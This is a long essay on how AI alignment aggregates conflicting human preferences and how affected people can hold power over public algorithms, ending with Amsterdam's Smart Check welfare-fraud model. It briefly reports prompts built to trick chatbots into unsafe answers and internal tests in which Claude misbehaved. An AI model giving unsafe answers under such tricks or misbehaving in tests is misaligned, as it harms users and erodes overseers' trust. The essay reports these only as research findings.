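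A minority gets its way in less than its share of disputes, even if everyone is honest, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Under the paper's formulas, a minority of 30 per cent gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all possible pairs of options, and in about 13 per cent if they agree on only a sixth.

Lying makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction by just enough to bring the average back to what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium (a state in which neither group could gain by changing its report) the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are nearly opposed and nearly equal in size, no such equilibrium exists, and the groups may keep changing their reports indefinitely. Feffer and colleagues also argue, less formally, that the members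 of a group don't need to conspire, because each has the same reason to exaggerate.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the reason to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. Another remedy is random dictatorship, in which the designer draws one person by lot and uses her preferences. Someone from a 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of being drawn, and nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate. But a single draw could set policy for a whole city. The city could draw again for each flat to share out influence over time, but two applicants in the same position would then face different rules by luck.

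### Preference training is a vote

Companies that train language models combine conflicting judgments on a very large scale. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a program fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to score responses, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people choose differently for reasons the data don't record, such as their income, the scores rank responses by Borda count, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

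Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. To use invented numbers, suppose the information makes each of 80 users worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 users better off by 20 units. Including it would give a net gain of 320 units, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data.

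The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explains part of the reason. If each person makes one comparison, the records look the same whether everyone is indifferent or half the people strongly favour each response. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart. The survey also notes that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before they train the model. This apparently routine data cleaning changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority. With the first housing panel's rankings, it would change the winner from Y to X.

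A Borda count can hurt large groups as well as small ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging may dilute a large group's strong preferences and erase rare but important ones. Developers can limit the damage by keeping a record of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number, using data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers, the standard model scored the unsafe answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Using the bottom of the range as the score reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

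People who compare responses are also limited to the options they are given, as the San Francisco parents were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 language models.

### Discussion instead of counting

When people talk to each other, they can change the options as well as their rankings. The housing panel might arrive at something like the council's published standard, which combines danger with waiting time and wasn't among the three options.

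In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a panel by lot. Its members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Ireland's 2016 assembly had 99 members and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 per cent of the votes favoured making it lawful without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66 per cent of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the panel's views were close to the public's, but they don't measure how many members changed their minds because of the discussion. Confident speakers can also dominate discussions, and the assembly still needed a vote to settle its disagreements.

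Polis, an online tool, handles far more people but doesn't let them reply to each other. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people with similar votes close together on a map and divides them into opinion groups. It can then rank statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 900 people are in one group and 100 in another:

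| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |

A simple count puts A first, while group-aware consensus puts B first. The small group nearly has a veto, but only because the software identified it as a group. Ten wheelchair users scattered across both groups would have no such protection. The measure also favours statements that nobody minds, which may be of little help in hard cases.

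AI mediation is meant to restore some of the exchange. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

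Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. Both effects are modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group may agree on something false. It also relies on a voting rule to choose between drafts, and members don't see the drafts that lost.

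### How AI companies have used public input

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers had no data on race and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles could not meet, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by group-aware consensus and kept enough of the top ones to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's existing "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. The cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement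 could reach with the support of about 85 per cent of each of the two opinion groups.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at mathematics and language, though people judging harmlessness slightly preferred the other model. The public's model was also two to three percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, probably because it refused more often to give an opinion, so asking for an impartial chatbot may produce one that reflects people's own views less closely.

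The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. The company said it added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The researchers chose the population, the example statements, the cut-off and the final wording, and Anthropic chose what to adopt.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an exercise with about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, and a model then ranked the same responses by following the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, since the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the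 rules. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals. Its internal reviewers adopted several, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers had a reasonable case for not simply following the rankings, because participants had judged single answers and not, for example, the effects of millions of people using a chatbot for political persuasion. But the company didn't ask participants about the final proposals, so participants had no chance to reply to that argument.

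*CoVal*, a follow-up from January 2026 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how conflict can disappear during aggregation. It published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context and another was to avoid religious commentary unless asked. The full dataset includes both, but a shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

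They also tested the criteria on 982 people. Scores based on the short version matched the group's combined ranking for 76 per cent of pairs of responses, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that a summary can reflect a group's combined ranking better than it reflects the choices of individual members.

OpenAI and Anthropic both seek outside views on how their models should behave, but they keep the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, public feedback is one input, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution.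 One discussion, about how mentors help people resist pressure, led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved less in several internal tests.

Lawfare, a law and policy publication, notes that only these two companies publish such stand-alone documents. It also says that "a handful of employees" at the leading developers design models through opaque internal processes. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation run through the AI platforms themselves, arguing that nothing else could reach enough people in time. That would solve the problem of scale, but the companies whose conduct was in question would own the platforms used for the consultation.

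### A vote at every stage of design

Bachmann and colleagues want to extend collective choice from training data, as discussed earlier, to the whole of development. People would decide whether to allow a use of AI, how to trade accuracy against energy use, and what a system must achieve before launch. They match each decision with a type of voting rule. For a numerical limit, such as the largest acceptable gap in error rates, they suggest taking the median of people's answers, which a single extreme answer barely changes.

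Under a proportional rule, participants would choose a constitution's principles much as voters elect the members of a committee. A group with 30 per cent of the participants could choose about 28 of 95 principles, including some that others dislike and that group-aware consensus would reject. The resulting constitution may contradict itself, leaving the model or its developers to resolve the conflicts.

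Bachmann and colleagues also treat the finished system as a voting rule, with people's stated preferences as votes and the system's output as the winner. An auditor could then test whether taking part ever hurts tenants by running the system on many questions, with and without their preferences, and counting how often including those preferences makes the answer worse for them. She could also look for groups that keep losing over a long series of decisions.

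One objection is that guarantees about a voting rule may not hold after training. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with a limited set of features can score response B above response A even when everyone prefers A. The model has to fit all its comparisons at once, and it may rank that pair wrongly to fit others better. The audit might catch this failure, but only if someone happens to test the right pair.

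Other objections concern who votes and on what. The proposal leaves it to a further democratic process, such as a council advised by experts, to decide who the stakeholders are for a given system and how much weight each should have. That council would need a rule for its own disagreements. Most people also have no view on model architecture, and Bachmann and colleagues accept that developers can easily dismiss the views of those who do by citing technical requirements. In their formal model, the company that builds the system chooses the voting rule but doesn't vote.

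## Giving participants power over the result

A fair voting rule does little for participants if the organisation running the vote can ignore the result. Anthropic, for example, was free to ignore the principles that the public voted for when it consulted them about a chatbot. City planners and political scientists developed ways to describe participants' power over decisions long before anyone consulted the public about software.

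### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s, several American anti-poverty programmes promised residents of poor neighbourhoods a part in planning, and residents and officials fought over what that meant. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of them, Model Cities. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as power and sorted the programmes into eight rungs by how much of it residents had. Applied to a welfare office that is designing a fraud score, the rungs might look like this:

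| Rung | What it would mean for claimants |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Their organisation runs the system and its budget |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold most of the seats on the board that approves it |
| 6. Partnership | They and the officials have to agree before the threshold changes |
| 5. Placation | Two of them sit on a board with ten officials |
| 4. Consultation | They answer a survey, and the office decides what to do with the answers |
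| 3. Informing | They get a leaflet about how the score works |
| 2. Therapy | Those who complain about false flags get a class on filling in forms |
| 1. Manipulation | They sign a statement supporting a system that nobody has explained |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

The rungs describe what residents can insist on, which doesn't always match what they get. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents at a meeting that they were taking part in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Denver, local shopkeepers were overcharging residents, and planners thought the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead of classes. Both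 cities consulted their residents, but only Denver changed its plan, and its residents could have done nothing if the planners had ignored them.

Philadelphia's residents reached partnership. The city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that they had not helped write. The leaders threatened to protest against the application, won two weeks to revise it, and replaced their advisory role with shared power. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which it used to pay its own planners and organisers. It also paid its leaders $7 a meeting, roughly $60 in today's money. The city's Model Cities agency had to settle any differences with the residents before sending a plan to the city council.

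Arnstein thought partnership worked best when leaders answered to an organised community and had money to hire and fire their own experts. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them, angry residents had demanded it.

### Three questions and a test

The ladder implies that a higher rung is always better. The political scientist Archon Fung objects that Arnstein merged a measure of influence with approval of it, although advice is sometimes the right role for the public. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, asks three separate questions instead:

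- **Who takes part?** An open meeting tends to attract wealthier and better-educated people. Organisers can also recruit from groups that usually stay away, draw names at random, or invite paid representatives.
- **How do they communicate and decide?** Participants may only listen, or they may state their preferences, develop them, bargain, or deliberate towards an agreement.
- **What authority do they have?** At the lowest level, they learn something and change nothing. Above that, they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide by themselves.

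A project can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a citizens' assembly may resemble the population and deliberate carefully but have no authority.

Fung argues that how much authority participants need depends on the problem. If officials have misread what people want, a good discussion may be enough, because they have reason to use what they learn. If the existing arrangement unfairly benefits the people who run it, they will typically ignore advice. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre had that problem in 1989, when a new left-wing government began to let open neighbourhood assemblies set priorities for the city's capital spending. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent, and sewer coverage rose from 45 to 98 per cent. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement was due to the assemblies and how much to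 the government that created them. Poorer residents were more likely than richer ones to attend, which is unusual for open meetings and probably happened because the assemblies dealt with things like sewers.

In a software project, the most useful test is whether the organiser can name the decision participants can change and the person who must follow their answer. An organiser who can't complete the sentence "If they say no, then … must …" is asking for advice and should tell participants so.

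| Arrangement | Decision that participants could change | Who had to follow their answer |
|---|---|---|
| American lung exercise, 2020 | None directly; they gave weights as advice | Nobody |
| Pittsburgh food charity's design | Which twelve recipients the dispatcher sees | The dispatcher, who picks from the twelve |
| Philadelphia's Model Cities programme | Whether a plan can go to the city council | The city's Model Cities agency |
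| Porto Alegre's budget | Which local investments come first | The city government |

An office can pass the test by giving claimants the final say over something trivial, such as the colour of a form. Anyone applying the test should therefore also ask which decisions the office has kept for itself.

### What two surveys found

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* covers 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they had input into the model, such as its features, objective function or thresholds, in only eight. No project let them reject AI as the solution. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects involved community members throughout.

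Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, gives a more encouraging picture. This atlas of 131 projects records the stages of development at which people took part, and a project can count at several stages. The two surveys use different categories, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Where people had input | 80 papers (2023) | 131 projects (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose, or how to formulate the problem | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
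| The model | 8 (10%) | 16 in training (12%), 9 in development (7%) |
| Governance | Not counted separately | 72 (55%) |

The surveys nearly agree about the model but differ about the system's purpose, largely because the researchers chose their cases differently. The 2023 review searched computing research for papers that used participatory methods, regardless of how much power those methods gave participants. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, and left out those that merely tested a product on users. That rule excludes many of the weak cases that make up much of the earlier review. Mushkani also looked for projects with oversight arrangements, which helps explain why the atlas contains many of them.

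The atlas records where people took part, but not how much they could change. For example, "governance" covers oversight boards but could also include a city's public list of its algorithms with a feedback form.

Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. Projects with communications staff or a duty to report to funders are easier to find than a tenants' group that keeps its records on paper. The atlas gives an end year for only 29 projects, so it can't show how long participation usually lasts.

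The 2023 review also included interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, who mostly wanted to share more power than they did, but company targets, funding and publication deadlines made this difficult. One had started with the people who were easiest to contact and regretted leaving out those the project was meant to benefit. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) found similar obstacles in British central government. Most of the eight civil servants and practitioners interviewed described a culture of risk aversion, in which officials feared opening their work to the public and the media. They also wanted senior leaders to set aside money for public engagement. Eight people can't represent a whole civil service, but this fear would help explain why officials prefer to consult late, when little can change.

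### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a model's answers participate through work, often without recognition, and have no say over the product they improve. Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly separate participation that improves an algorithm's performance from participation that improves the design process or lets a community explore what it wants, though a company can truthfully call all these kinds participatory.

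The 2023 review supports part of this criticism. In 57 of the 68 projects that drew out people's preferences or values, the designers met the participants only once. Those participants never saw what the designers made of their answers, which is a poor basis for claiming that they shaped the system. This doesn't show that the designers meant to mislead anyone, and the interviews suggest that many did not.

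Pandey and Saxena argue that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem. Their idea of a legibility trap, which they also apply to Allegheny County's screening tool, comes from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society into standard categories to administer it. An agency has to account for its consultations with records such as attendance counts and coded feedback. The categories in these records have room for a request for a clearer letter, but not for an objection that the system shouldn't exist. The agency usually sets the categories before the first meeting, so a kinder facilitator can't fix this.

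### Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena tested the idea on 22 documents from three American cases. In one, Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. It used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Civil rights groups organised against the contract for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate defended his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

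Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned an objection to racial surveillance into one preference about public safety among others, which others could then outweigh. They may be right, but they rely on a radio station's report of the meeting, which can't show everything the council considered. Tate may also have understood Petty and disagreed. If so, Petty was heard but lost the vote, although that may feel the same as not being heard after years of campaigning.

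The campaign did lead to a law. Since 2021, Detroit has required a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the police can acquire it without approval in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what those are. Petty called this a slippery slope and described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider such exhaustion itself a harm, which agencies cause when they repeatedly collect testimony and don't respond to it.

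Oakland went further. After residents organised against a planned surveillance centre, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that helped Oakland partly escape the trap:

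- The law provided a way to refuse before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The department had to justify the technology, instead of residents having to prove that it was harmful.
- The department had to report every year.

The police have to follow the council's decision, but the council only has to consider the commission's advice, so the power to refuse belongs to elected politicians. The commission makes them decide in public, with an independent opinion to consider.

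Even this arrangement had problems. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission consisted of nine volunteers and had no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

Pandey and Saxena say that a single public AI system would refute their argument if a well-run design process had given the community real control over it without any outside legal authority. They found none in the studies they reviewed, though their sample is small. Their claim still allows for consultations that improve a system because officials choose to listen, as Denver's planners did.

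### Is advice enough?

Some practitioners interviewed for the 2023 review defended modest consultation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time but called this "better than nothing". Fung quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. If designers mainly lack that kind of knowledge, hearing complaints may be all they need. For example, a claimant can explain in ten minutes why a question on a form produces wrong answers, and a sensible office will fix the question even if she has no vote.

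The meeting is better than nothing only if the office would have launched the same system without it. If the meeting helps the office launch a system that opponents would otherwise have stopped, those opponents would have been better off not attending.

Consultation also works badly when people don't know what they could ask for. In Arnstein's account, surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them had assumed that a modest request was most likely to succeed, and they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The welfare office would make the same mistake if it asked claimants how to improve a fraud score without telling them that it could spend the money on finding people who are missing out on benefits.

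A stronger argument against giving panels power is that elected bodies should decide. Taxpayers have a stake in a fraud score too, and they can vote out a council but not a panel of claimants. Arnstein listed other objections to community control, including that it breaks up public services, costs more, and lets opportunists in poor neighbourhoods exploit their neighbours as outsiders did before them. She wrote that people should not take these objections lightly.

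Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued at the time that city councils already represented the community. Adam Walinsky answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 people, about as many as Cincinnati. It got no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years, and it elected its first member of Congress in 1968 only after a lawsuit. A council can therefore represent a city fairly well overall while neglecting one part of it for decades.

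The argument from elections is strong against a panel that could force a city to buy a system or spend its money. It is weaker against a panel that could only delay a system or make the council vote on it openly, because elected politicians would still have the final say. They can also hand over a decision, as Porto Alegre's government did with much of its budget. A private company can't use this argument, because its customers didn't elect its board.

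### What the law requires

Laws on participation mostly create duties to consult, which an organisation can meet by asking people and then doing what it had planned. Duties to comply, which make it follow the answer, are much rarer. As of December 2026, the main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it requires | Must the organisation follow the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Seek the views of the people whose data it will use, "where appropriate" | No |
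| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights (from December 2027) | No; the article doesn't require it to ask them |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Seek feedback from users and the public on "high-impact" AI | No |
| German Works Constitution Act | Agree with the works council before introducing technology that can monitor staff | Yes, or a board decides for both sides |
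| IEEE 7000 | Identify stakeholders' values and turn them into requirements | No, and the standard is voluntary |

Article 35 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Paragraph 9 covers consultation during the assessment but lets the organisation protect commercial interests and security. In guidance issued in 2017, European data protection authorities ask organisations to record their reasons if they go against people's views or decide not to seek them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July.

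Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, and how people can complain. Only the law's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups.

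The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which include Article 27, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems that decide on matters such as welfare or jobs, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, since European standards bodies had published only one.

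In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 memo that had specifically listed affected communities among the groups agencies should consult. The new memo tells agencies to offer people an appeal where appropriate, and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the requirements in writing.

German works councils, which employees elect, have much more power. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council assessing AI has had a clearer right to bring in an expert at the employer's expense, much as Philadelphia's residents could hire their own planners. These rights protect only employees, so a bank's staff could delay software that tracks how they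 handle loan applications, but the applicants whom the bank scores have no comparable right.

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by a professional association of engineers, sets out a process for drawing out stakeholders' values, ranking them and tracing each one to a design requirement. The process resembles van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements. An organisation complies by following the process, and its managers still decide which values take priority.

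### Keeping power after launch

Participants need ways to see what a system is doing and to stop it, because both the system and the people it affects can change after launch. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers that describe the algorithms they use and invite feedback. Britain's standard template for the same purpose became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but there were only 33 entries by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The number of entries shows whether officials publish, but neither it nor the atlas measures whether anyone reads the entries or whether a comment has ever changed a system.

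The evidence on appeals is better, though it comes from health insurance. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but a right to appeal helps only those who use it. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed, which was about 9.6 per cent of all refusals. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases, so we can't assume that four-fifths of the other refusals were also mistaken. But a small number of appeals doesn't prove that a welfare office's system rarely errs.

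Scheduled review gives participants another chance to object, without each person having to bring a case. In Oakland, this review was weakened because the commission depended on the police for documents. A city can reduce this problem by making approval expire after a year, so that a department loses the system if it hasn't supplied its figures by then.

Participation takes time, and participants need to be paid for it. A 1968 federal review of Model Cities found that residents were attending three to five meetings a week and that most didn't know they could claim for babysitting and travel. People also need to believe that the work will lead to something. In Chicago, residents and police officers have met since the 1990s to plan how to deal with crime in each of 280 small areas. In surveys, more than one in ten residents said they had attended. Fung thinks shared authority matters here because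 people are reluctant to give up their evenings for discussions that may change nothing. Even so, in most areas a few residents did much of the work.

The strongest power after launch is the power to suspend the system. The welfare office could combine it with review and payment in a rule like this:

> The claimants' panel may suspend the fraud score if any claimant waits more than a week for money during an investigation, or if the office doesn't give the panel its yearly error rates by 1 March. The head of the office must switch the score off within two working days. Investigators will then choose claims at random. Only the city council can restore the score, by a public vote, after it has heard the panel and published its reasons. The office will pay panel members for their time and fund an analyst whom the panel chooses.

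The rule specifies the decision and the person who must carry it out. It also leaves the final choice to elected politicians, who would have to defend it to voters. The office might object that a hostile panel could suspend the score over one late payment. To prevent this, it could raise the limit to, say, ten late payments a month, provided it negotiates the number with the panel before launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no such power when it asked the city to stop its welfare check.

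## The steps together in Amsterdam's welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, software to select which benefit applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay much-needed payments. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written by reporters from three news organisations, follows the project until it ended in 2023.

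### From the aim to a score

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. The city took for granted that the task was to choose whom to investigate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, later asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

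The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Its labels came from 3,400 past investigations, so the city had a selective labels problem. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind the journalists' audit, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the benefit population. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

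The designers chose 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. They left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and someone from the income department made the final decision.

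For its fairness criterion, the city chose what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share: the people wrongly flagged in a group, divided by everyone in that group. Equal shares would spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The first model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
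| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The rates also imply that 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Those shares are probably far higher than among ordinary applicants, so the figures are better for comparing the groups than for predicting how many people the model would flag in practice.

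The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups. But the city's own criterion doesn't give blameless people in each group the same risk of being flagged. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 25.86 per cent of blameless Dutch ones, because the same share of mistakes would have fallen on fewer blameless people. The criterion is easier to calculate, though, because the city would have to check only the flagged applications, whereas the third measure also requires knowing how many of the others were in order.

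### What the Participation Council changed

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on welfare. Officials first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021.

The council objected to using year of birth, arguing that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. The designers removed age and cut the number of variables they had been considering. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also credits the council with making the team take more care to show that it used personal data responsibly.

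After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The council was right that nearly all the people the software profiled would be innocent of fraud. But the 3 per cent figure somewhat understates what the model could find, since it also looked for serious errors, and caseworkers already read every application.

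This advice was not binding, which puts the arrangement at "consultation" on Arnstein's ladder. The council could change what went into the model but not whether the city used it. De Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal like the one over child benefits.

Elected councillors had even less influence before the pilot. They learned of the project in March 2023, about four years after design work began and the same month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote. The council did get a formal say in April 2024, when it agreed with the decision to stop.

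By then the Participation Council no longer existed. The decision to withdraw its founding ordinance records that the city's executive proposed abolishing the council on 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). The proposal came within weeks of the end of Smart Check, though the timing alone doesn't show a connection. The rules for the council's successor bar former members from appointment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The new body has at most twelve seats, and an October 2025 amendment reserves at least six of them for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

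### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council asked the city to stop, the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

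The city then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Their bias was in the opposite direction, and they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. The standard formula gives each combination of group and label a weight equal to the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the records cover 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, of whom 400 and 600 were investigation-worthy:

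| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
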